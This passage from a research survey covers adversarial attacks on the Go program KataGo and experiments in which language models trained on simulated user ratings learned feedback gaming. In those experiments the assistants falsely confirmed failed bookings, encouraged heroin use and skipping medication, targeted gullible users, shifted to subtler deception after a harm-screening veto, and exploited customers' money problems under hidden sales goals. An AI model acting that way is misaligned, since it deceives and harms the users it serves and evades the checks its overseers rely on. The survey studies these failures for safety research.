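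This stopped the known attack. Two months in, Wu commented on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* that KataGo's predictions for many ring positions had already shifted dramatically and were still improving. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original cyclic adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%). Before the repair, KataGo without search had lost all 1,000 games.

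But the adversary had trained only against the old KataGo. When Wang and colleagues froze the repaired network and trained the adversary further against it, the retrained adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

### New attacks on the repaired KataGo

Tseng and colleagues, including Wang, Gleave and Pelrine, investigated whether a superhuman Go program could be made robust at all. Go looked like a favourable case because KataGo is far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and beginners can learn to defend a ring after a short explanation. The game is also zero-sum, so a defence against strange play need not weaken normal play. The team judged each defence by whether the program still made losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computation an attacker needed, and whether more search overcame the weakness.

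The first targets were KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had more than twice as much training on ring positions as the May 2023 network. The December network never lost to the original cyclic adversary. The adversary was then trained further against that network, using 8% as much computing as the defence, and won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy.

The table shows how the attacks did at particular levels of search. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the research.

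| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids any move that would repeat an earlier whole-board position, and doesn't involve rings. The adversary sets up a shape in which KataGo plays a pointless stone and lets the adversary capture two. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids it, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its input marks the moves that superko forbids, and giving up the two stones would have gained it nothing even without the rule. Training this adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

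In a LessWrong discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu suggested that the network had apparently learned to ignore the choice of superko rule in these positions, because the choice makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions and similar shapes are common and harmless in normal games. When he changed the rule in the network's input, its predictions for these positions stayed the same. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, which would explain why more search corrects it more easily than it corrects mistakes about rings.

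In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network with a longer and larger ring.

The repair did make KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary had won 72% of its games even when the old KataGo used ten million visits, while the new one won only 27% against the December network at 65,536. But during the year of extra training on rings, the attackers' win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% against the May network to 65% against the December network. The later adversary was trained further from the earlier one, so it is hard to say whether the network itself had become easier to attack.

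### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer wanted to preserve its normal strength, so he trained it on few ring positions. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength in exchange for more adversarial training. They started with the unrepaired KataGo and the original cyclic adversary, and trained the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When its win rate stopped rising, they froze it and trained the adversary until it won most of its games or used up its training budget.

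Each victim quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Its win rate seldom reached 100%, even though the adversary was a weak player, and the victim remained vulnerable when it searched very little. Victims also kept their defences against adversaries from earlier rounds.

The ninth adversary trained for longer than the others, using 26% as much computing as the final victim. It won 42% of its games against that victim at 65,536 visits. It also beat the victims from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, whose adversaries had done poorly against them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. A developer who had stopped after the eighth round could easily have concluded that the defence had worked.

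An outside attacker would have access to the finished program but not to the intermediate versions. To imitate one, the team took an early version of the cyclic adversary, from before it had learned to attack rings, and trained it against the final victim. It still learned a ring attack. With less than 5% of the victim's computing, it won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but at 4,096 visits it won only 4% and its progress stalled. The original adversary had improved rapidly against the unrepaired KataGo at high levels of search, so the nine rounds had made the program somewhat harder to beat at those levels.

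The adversaries in all nine rounds attacked rings. They varied the ring's size and position, and especially the stones inside it. A human would find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but a victim that had learned to handle some of them could still lose to another. Wu pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that the number of possible ring fights is enormous, because the groups inside and outside can each have many shapes and numbers of liberties. An adversary that finds one weakness gains little from finding others, so each round of training removes only a few.

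### A different kind of network

Wu attributes the ring weakness partly to KataGo's convolutional network, in which most calculations combine information from neighbouring points. In early 2023, he was more than 70% confident that this design and scarce data were the main causes.

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can connect distant points within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program through self-play, which took 563 days of computing on one V100 processor. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans at 32,768 visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals.

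The transformer had the same weakness. After further training, the cyclic adversary won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause, although a much deeper transformer or another design might do better.

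In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues found in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that architecture still matters. They compared a hybrid network, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, with a purely convolutional network trained on the same data. In a test based on 24 of the cyclic adversary's games, the probability of a successful attack was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid. However, the test used old attacks, and KataGo's repair had also worked very well against old attacks but failed against new ones.

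### Is self-play the cause?

With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may stop exploring and never expose a mistake that both sides share.

The team argued by elimination but had ruled out only one alternative. The vulnerable programs had all learned through neural networks as well as self-play, and the paper leaves open whether the cause is self-play or deep learning more generally. Training a comparable program without self-play would test this directly.

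Ju and colleagues came close to running that test, although their experiment had another purpose. To save computation, they trained both of their full-board networks to imitate one million games between strong human players. The convolutional network was still vulnerable to the attack with a probability of about 70%, so a network can have the weakness without ever having played itself.

Rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so a lack of examples could partly explain both results. It can't fully explain them, because victims in the nine-round experiment played thousands of games against opponents that built rings and still failed when the ring looked slightly different. Wu's account fits both facts. In it, self-play explores ordinary capturing fights well enough, but the network doesn't apply what it learns there to rings and has to learn each kind of ring fight almost separately.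 On this account, self-play contributes to the weakness by seldom producing rings, and another source of games with as few rings would leave the same weakness.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The attack on the May 2024 network seems to be the latest published measurement of KataGo's resistance to a newly trained adversary. Later evidence is less direct. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of a large enough ring and the surrounding groups will continue to fool the network.

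KataGo's training log lists new strong networks in March and April 2026, and *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, announces a KataGo network based on transformers. The log's strength ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they can rise without any improvement against an attacker who plays differently. Tseng and colleagues' results also give little reason to expect switching to a transformer to remove the weakness.

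In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin did not use Pelrine's trick. In the deciding game, he avoided complicated fights and turned his early lead into territory. The match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength under those conditions and does not show whether the repair worked.

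### Training against a growing set of opponents

All of these defences ended with a frozen program that the next attacker could practise against. Policy-space response oracles, the method that Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead make the search for exploits part of training. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, describe the procedure. Each player starts with a small collection of policies, and training repeats four steps:

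1. Let the players' policies play one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which choosing a policy counts as one move. Solve it, for example by finding a Nash equilibrium. This gives each player $i$ a mixture $\sigma_i$, which specifies how often to use each policy in its collection.
3. Freeze the mixtures and train a new policy for each player against the others' mixture, written $\sigma_{-i}$:

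$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

4. Add the new policies to the collections and return to the first step.

The opponent in step 3 is still frozen, so each new policy is trained on an ordinary one-player problem and can learn a narrow exploit. But that policy then joins the collection, and the next mixture has to account for it as well as all the older policies.

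Rock-paper-scissors shows how this differs from retraining only against the latest attack. Suppose both players begin with a policy that always plays rock. The best response is to always play paper. In the game restricted to rock and paper, the solution is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. A defender that prepared only for the latest attack would switch back to rock and restart the cycle. Once all three policies are in the table, the solution is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can gain anything against that mixture.

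The amount that the players could still gain by switching to a best response serves as a measure of progress:

$$\rho(\sigma) = \sum_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})\Big].$$

The most an attacker could gain against a fixed policy is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In Go, a developer could only estimate this gain by training an attacker. If the attacker got stuck, as three did in the nine-round experiment, the estimate would be too low.

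The other difficulty is the amount of computation, since every round needs a separate training run for each player. Bighashdel and colleagues reduce it by recording one set of games in which everyone follows the current mixtures, then training all the new policies from those recordings. However, the recordings may contain few of the situations that an exploit would lead to. A ring attack would be a hard case, because normal play seldom produces rings. Their best remedy has the players occasionally deviate from their mixtures during recording. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, this was nearly as accurate as the full method and used a fraction of the games.

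League training includes opponents trained to find weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind used it for AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in *StarCraft II* in 2019. The league's main agents train against one another and against frozen copies of past members. Other agents, called exploiters, train to beat the main agents or the whole league, and don't need to be good all-round players. Frozen copies of the exploiters then join the league, so the main agents must learn to beat them too. The developers restarted exploiters from time to time, which encouraged them to look for new weaknesses. In the nine rounds of Go training, by contrast, each adversary continued training from the previous one, and all of them attacked rings.

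The population training that Czempin and Gleave tested in 2022 is simpler because none of the opponents specialises in finding exploits. In laser tag, it slowed new adversaries but did not stop them.

Tseng and colleagues think methods that use many policies are promising for Go, but they did not test them. Producing enough attacks would take a lot of computing, since the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much as the defences. They also suggest letting the finished program keep learning while an attacker is probing it.

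### Fixed opponents compared with self-play

If training against a fixed opponent teaches only how to beat that opponent, self-play should produce better all-round players. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested this prediction more directly, and two of them used language models.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game. In self-play, one model played both sides and kept updating. For comparison, they trained models against three fixed opponents: a program that moved at random and two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. They tested the trained models on other games and on reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and science.

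Self-play worked best. Training on all three games this way raised one small model's average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Performance collapsed when models trained against random moves. Models trained against fixed language models improved at first, then levelled off.

Liu and colleagues see the following win rates as confirmation that the model facing Gemini learned to exploit it.

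| Training step | Model trained against Gemini, playing Gemini | Self-play model, playing itself from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

But a win rate against a fixed opponent can also rise because the player is improving overall, and a win rate near 50% against a recent copy is normal in self-play whether or not it is. The stronger evidence is that training against Gemini brought smaller gains on the other tests. That fits overfitting to Gemini, but it doesn't identify an exploit the way masking the robots' victims or analysing KataGo's lost games did.

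In self-play, the two sides have opposite rewards, and one may start with an advantage, such as moving first. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each result with the average for that role in that game. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%.

In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a language model on six games. Each version played against a random player, a search program set to one of six strengths, or itself. Before training, the model won about 57% of its games against the random player, but only 35% against the weakest search program and 5% against the strongest. After training, the version that had played itself did best on average against four test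 opponents.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the games. Against a much weaker or stronger opponent, the same moves kept leading to the same result, so the model had fewer different moves to learn from. Self-play produced the most different moves, with a good balance between those that usually led to wins and those that usually led to losses. Repeating the examples from games against the weakest search program to match the number from self-play made the results worse.

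In this procedure the model collected its games before training on them, so even its "self-play" opponent stayed fixed during data collection. The benefit therefore seems to have come from playing an opponent of similar strength, not one that kept changing.

Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, found results that fit the idea of exploitation less well. Big 2 is a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. Patwa trained each agent against its current self, earlier saved versions of itself, or only "Smart", a fixed program with hand-written rules. Each agent then played 1,000 games against each of three simple programs, including Smart. An average player would win 25% of games.

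| Learning method | Training opponents | Wins against random play | Wins against a greedy program | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Earlier selves | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Current self | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Earlier selves | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
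| Monte Carlo Q | Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Monte Carlo Q learns to predict the final score that follows from each move. With both methods, agents that trained against their current selves did better against Smart than agents that trained only against Smart. With unlimited training, an agent that faced only Smart should learn a best response to it and do at least as well against it as any other agent. The agents that trained only against Smart had not reached that point after 320,000 games.

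Patwa suggests that Smart, which always makes the same choice in the same situation, led the agent through too narrow a range of games. Another possible explanation is the amount of data. In current self-play, the agent controlled all four seats and learned from every decision, so it got roughly four times as many examples per game as it did against Smart, where it controlled only one seat.

The Monte Carlo Q results give some support to training against a fixed opponent. Agents trained against Smart did better than agents trained against earlier versions of themselves in all three tests. The differences are small, between 1.1 and 2.6 percentage points, and Patwa trained each agent only once, so they could be due to chance. The other gaps in the table could be too, although the PPO agents ranked in the same order against every opponent.

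These experiments used competitive games. Carroll and colleagues had found the opposite in the cooperative game *Overcooked*, where an agent trained with a frozen model of human players worked better with real people than one trained with itself.

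## 2024 to 2025: language models that learned to manipulate simulated users

The rules decided who won in Go and the simulated sports, but when a developer trains an assistant on its users' ratings, the users decide how well it did. The assistant can earn a higher score by being more helpful, or by getting people to give high ratings to replies that harm them. Williams and colleagues call the second method feedback gaming, and in 2024 they tested whether ordinary training would produce it.

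User ratings are free, which gives companies a reason to train on them. But an assistant may have a lot of information about the user it is talking to, whereas it usually has none about a paid rater who will judge its reply later.

### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues built four environments:

- In *therapy-talk*, users describe a problem such as gambling, smoking or violent anger, and are tempted to give in to it.
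- In *booking-assistance*, users want a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user cannot see.
- In *action-advice*, users are unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping their medication. A language model estimates how likely they are to do it after reading the assistant's reply, and the program then decides at random, using that estimate. Users who go ahead always enjoy it, which can raise their later ratings.
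- In *political-questions*, users ask for the assistant's opinion in words that give away their own.

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the assistant never saw the same one twice. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

A frozen copy of the same model supplied the ratings, except in action-advice, where its ratings were too unrealistic and GPT-4o-mini replaced it. The rating model had to put itself in the user's place and score each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues took the probability $p(k)$ that it gave to each score $k$ and used the average as the reward:

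$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\, p(k).$$

If the model was evenly split between 4 and 8, for example, the reply earned 6.

In each round of training, the assistant had a new batch of conversations. The best-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) then made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. Training continued until the ratings levelled off, and Williams and colleagues kept the version with the highest average rating, as a developer probably would.

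### What the assistants learned

Before training, the assistant behaved well almost everywhere, with some lapses in action-advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The assistant told a chef who was nervous about a critic's visit that a small hit of heroin was a great idea. It confirmed a table at a restaurant whose reservation system was down, and it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. When a user asked whether politics sometimes requires violence, it said yes and praised Stalin.

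The table shows average ratings out of 10. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful behaviour can win their approval. In therapy-talk, gameable users want encouragement to give in, while the other users want help to stop.

| Assistant's training | Therapy, gameable users | Therapy, other users | Booking | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 6.79 | 2.91 | 8.35 | 6.76 |
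| Therapy, all users gameable | 8.61 | 1.42 | 4.62 | 8.00 | 9.56 |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | 6.50 | 7.14 | 2.89 | 8.23 | 6.60 |
| Booking | 3.87 | 6.33 | 8.28 | 8.37 | 6.93 |
| Advice | 5.66 | 7.14 | 7.68 | 9.50 | 6.36 |
| Politics | 4.54 | 6.42 | 2.46 | 8.41 | 9.62 |

The second row is a cross-partner evaluation. Training only with gameable users doubled the assistant's rating with them, but its rating with other therapy users fell from 6.79 to 1.42. Some learned behaviors also carried over to new tasks. The assistant trained on action-advice scored 7.68 in booking-assistance, a task it had never trained on, because it had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded.

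Because a harmful reply can still get a high rating, Williams and colleagues measured harm separately. They had GPT-4o-mini score the conversations for harm, lying and similar behaviour. In the action-advice environment, they instead measured how often users took the risky step. Problematic behaviour rose in all four environments, and the researchers found the same pattern with three Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

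Williams and colleagues also had a trained assistant write out its reasoning before it answered. This did not prevent harmful advice, which the assistant almost always justified as good for the user. In one test, the notes included a claim that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill this user, yet the assistant advised against the drug in only 1 of 20 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to why a model gives an answer.

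### When only 2% of users are gameable

Many people trying to quit smoking would rate honest advice highly, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. The assistant received notes about each user, which described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

The assistant learned to treat gameable users differently even when they made up only 2% of all users. Williams and colleagues showed it two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. Both versions sent the same message and differed only in their character traits. The assistant helped the non-gameable Mateo look for the causes of his anger, but told the gameable one to yell more often and with more passion.

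A simple calculation shows why being rare doesn't protect these users. Let $p$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the assistant can see. Suppose harmful encouragement earns $G$ more points than good advice from a gameable user, and $L$ fewer points from anyone else. Encouragement then earns more on average if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

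From the first two rows of the table, roughly, $G = 8.61 - 4.30 = 4.31$ and $L = 6.79 - 1.42 = 5.37$, so encouragement gives a better result on average once the assistant is about 55% sure that the user will respond well to it. Clear notes can make the assistant almost certain about a particular user, even if such users are rare. Their share of the population matters only when the assistant has trouble telling them from other users.

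A developer would not notice this from the average rating. The figures in the table imply that, in a population where 2% of users are gameable, training raised the average from 6.74 to 7.13. Gameable users account for only 0.04 points of that increase. The rest came from the other 98%, whose replies were rated somewhat higher.

Williams and colleagues also tried weaker hints than telling the assistant that a user is gullible. Half the users in these tests were gameable. In one version, the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to use this difference even faster than it had learned to use gullibility. In another version, there were no notes, and the users' opening messages differed only subtly. In a third, the opening messages were identical, so the assistant had to work out who was gameable from the user's next message. The assistant made more mistakes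 in these last two versions, where about 75% of conversations with gameable users and about 20% of those with other users were harmful.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This made little difference, even when the examples were as much as 75% of the data, though it did improve the assistant's results on public tests. In one test, a model completes each sentence 25 times. The chance of at least one toxic completion was 12% before any training and 4% for the therapy-talk assistant trained with added safety data. That assistant still encouraged gameable users to harm themselves, yet a developer relying on this test would have judged it safer than the original.

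The assistant trained with users of whom 2% were gameable scored about the same as the original on this test and on two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. None of these tests contained the notes that triggered its harmful behaviour.

The second safeguard was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation before training and removed those it judged harmful. Williams and colleagues tried versions with a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The veto often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to give harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained.

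In the booking-assistance task, the veto could stop the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then began talking users out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. The assistant agreed that subtitles can be tiring, suggested trying a short film first, and never mentioned the error. GPT-4o-mini often let such conversations through, although it had been told that users could not see errors and that hiding them was deceptive. As with the retrained runner in *You Shall Not Pass*, blocking one exploit led training to another, which in this case was harder to spot.

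### Were the simulated users built to be gullible?

An obvious objection is that the experimenters created this weakness themselves, whereas nobody designed KataGo to misjudge rings. In the therapy-talk cases about overspending, they instructed the rating model that gameable users would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, so an assistant that affirmed it was doing what the reward was set up to encourage. Williams and colleagues add that these users aren't really gullible in how they rate, because they consistently reward support for what they already want to do.

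The researchers also concede that real booking tools don't always fail and that risky choices don't always turn out well. They say it would take experiments with real use to find out how often such manipulation occurs in practice.

Their main answer is that the argument requires only a few users who rate this way, as the 2% result shows. They give several reasons to expect such users. People like to hear that they are right. They often rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and they may not see what the assistant did. A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, that found similar effects with human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks.

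This answers the objection that most people are not like the simulated users. It is less convincing about whether an assistant could recognise the few who are, since real users seldom say that they believe everything a chatbot tells them. The objection also has less force in booking-assistance, where the rating instructions said only that the user doesn't like errors, and the model still learned to lie. Anyone who can't see the error might be pleased with a false confirmation until they arrive at the restaurant.

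Persuasion researchers have run into a similar problem. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) says that simulated listeners are often unrealistically compliant or arbitrarily stubborn. It proposes giving the listener an explicit psychological structure and rewarding the persuader for each change in the listener's internal beliefs. A more realistic listener would help, but rewarding changes in its beliefs makes the reward depend even more on the simulator, so any error in those simulated beliefs becomes an error in the reward.

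### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They based each message on a real source text and instructed the model to stay faithful to it. They did not tell their simulated audiences to reward anything harmful.

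GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. Some were fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member read two messages, wrote their thoughts, and chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict what each audience member thought. With a source text $a$, two messages $m_1$ and $m_2$, the winning message $m_y$ and the thoughts $t_1, \dots, t_{20}$, text feedback minimises

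$$-\log \pi(m_y \mid a) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2),$$

averaged over the training examples. Without the sum, this is rejection fine-tuning.

GPT-4o then checked the sales messages for unfair or deceptive claims. In the election and social media messages, it flagged any figure that was not in the source, which El and Zou counted as disinformation. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

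| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description named no material. In another, it put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. Populist language in the campaign speeches also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

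El and Zou conclude that competing for an audience makes language models less honest. The evidence is fairly good for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, but weaker for sales. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The counts are also small. In the sales task, Qwen's flagged pitches rose from about 9 to about 13 out of 1,024, and repeated checks of the untrained model ranged from 7 to 11. Qwen's deceptive pitches also increased when its win rate barely moved, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from what the audience rewarded. Training another model on randomly chosen pitches would help separate these two causes.

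El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, but disinformation in campaign speeches did not. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour had risen with the first audience but fell slightly with this one.

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. Across 49 products, participants chose between pitches Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback, and they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). That is 6.2 points above an even split, close to the 5.9-point gain with the simulated audience. However, only 38 people made those choices, and El and Zou treated every choice as independent in their significance test.

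This result shows that skill learned from a simulated audience can transfer to people, but not that the deception transferred. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were flagged. Even if people had preferred every flagged pitch, that would explain only about 1.3 points of the gain, so most of the gain must have come from something else in the writing.

### Fluent exploits

The therapy-talk assistant did badly once its partner changed, just as the adversary in *You Shall Not Pass* was nearly useless against a runner that could not see it.

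The language model's exploit is harder for an observer to notice, though. A robot lying on the ground appears to be failing, and an amateur can see that KataGo's opponent plays badly, but a false booking confirmation looks like good service. Someone reading the conversation can't detect it without also seeing the error message.

People could beat the Go adversary because they did not share KataGo's blind spot. But a lie about a booking exploits missing information, and a real person may lack the same information as the simulated user. El and Zou point out that AI assistants may do more of people's shopping. In some markets, the difference between simulated and real customers could then disappear, and any quirk a sales model had learned to exploit in training might still work.

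### Later tests in 2026

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from simulated users to simulated institutions in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a language model to write plans for getting the best result under a set of regulations. A second, frozen model worked out the consequences of each plan and scored them. In 32 of the 72 environments, the regulations were real ones with known loopholes, but without the amendments that later closed them.

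During training, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes, although nobody had told it to look for them. The same model found 43% when the researchers prompted it repeatedly without training. Whenever the model found a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it. The search then shifted to subtler loopholes, as it did after the veto in booking-assistance.

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the trained model was exploiting the regulations or the scoring model. The trained model could not reliably predict which of two plans the scoring model would prefer, and they took this as evidence that it was exploiting the regulations. This is weak evidence, because a policy can exploit a partner without being able to predict its choices when asked. The match with real loopholes is better evidence for their conclusion.

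Training on a conflicting incentive does not always increase deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that after 50 steps of reinforcement learning, lying rose by 2 percentage points when training favoured business goals and fell by 2 when it favoured honesty. Neither change was statistically significant, though longer training might have had a larger effect.

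A model may not need this kind of training to target vulnerable people. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models a hidden sales goal in their instructions. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason for accepting the voucher.

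Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. To test whether the models were targeting vulnerability, Jiang and colleagues compared each message with a nearly identical one from a customer who was calm or had plenty of money. Across nine open models, a direct sales goal raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money problems than for those without. However, the models were slightly less likely to exploit customers who said they knew little about the subject than those who said they knew a lot. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the hidden goal in no more than 2.1% of its replies.

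The study also helps explain why the veto missed so much. When Jiang and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to pick out exploitative replies, the models averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

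## 2025 to 2026: simulator hacking measured in conversational agents

In most of the manipulation experiments, the simulated people both talked to the assistant and rated its performance. Developers of customer-service agents usually have one language model play the customer and a program or another language model score the result, so flattering the customer is not enough to get a good score. An agent can still hack the simulator by finding ways of talking that make this particular customer unusually helpful. Several papers from 2026 measured how large this problem is and tried to fix it.

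### Scoring an agent with a database

*LOGIGEN*, a paper mostly by researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, builds practice tasks for agents in areas such as travel, banking and retail. Each task has a database, a set of rules and a simulated customer whose full instructions the agent cannot see. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to read or change the database, which enforces the rules itself. In a corporate travel task, for example, a flight that costs more than $1,000 needs a manager's approval before the agent can issue the ticket.

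A target copy of the database contains the correct result. If $D(s)$ is the number of records that appear in only one of the two databases, the agent's progress after turn $t$ is

$$P_t = 1 - \frac{\min\big(D(s_t),\, D(s_0)\big)}{D(s_0)},$$

and the reward for the turn is the change in progress, $P_t - P_{t-1}$. A turn that breaks a rule earns a fixed penalty instead. If the task is to add four records, the first correct one raises $P$ from 0 to 0.25 and earns 0.25. The customer's opinion of the agent has no effect on this calculation.

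The training method is a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which all the training experiments in this section use. The agent attempts the same task several times, eight in this case, and the method compares the attempts. An attempt with total reward $R_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes the agent's words in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages are about 1.7 and −0.6. The advantages depend only on these rewards, so a successful attempt gets the same advantage whether the agent understood the rules or used a phrase that led the simulated customer to give away a detail early.

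### A more predictable customer

A language model picks each word at random from a list of candidates, each with its own probability. Temperature is a setting that makes this choice more or less random. If $p(w)$ is the model's original probability for the word $w$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.1, two words with probabilities of 60% and 40% would have probabilities of 98% and 2% instead, so the model gives nearly the same reply every time.

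*LOGIGEN* reports an experiment that varied only the simulated customer's temperature. The researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter agent twice with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, once at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.0. They then tested both agents on *τ²-bench*, a newer version of *τ-bench*, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and also with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had been trained with.

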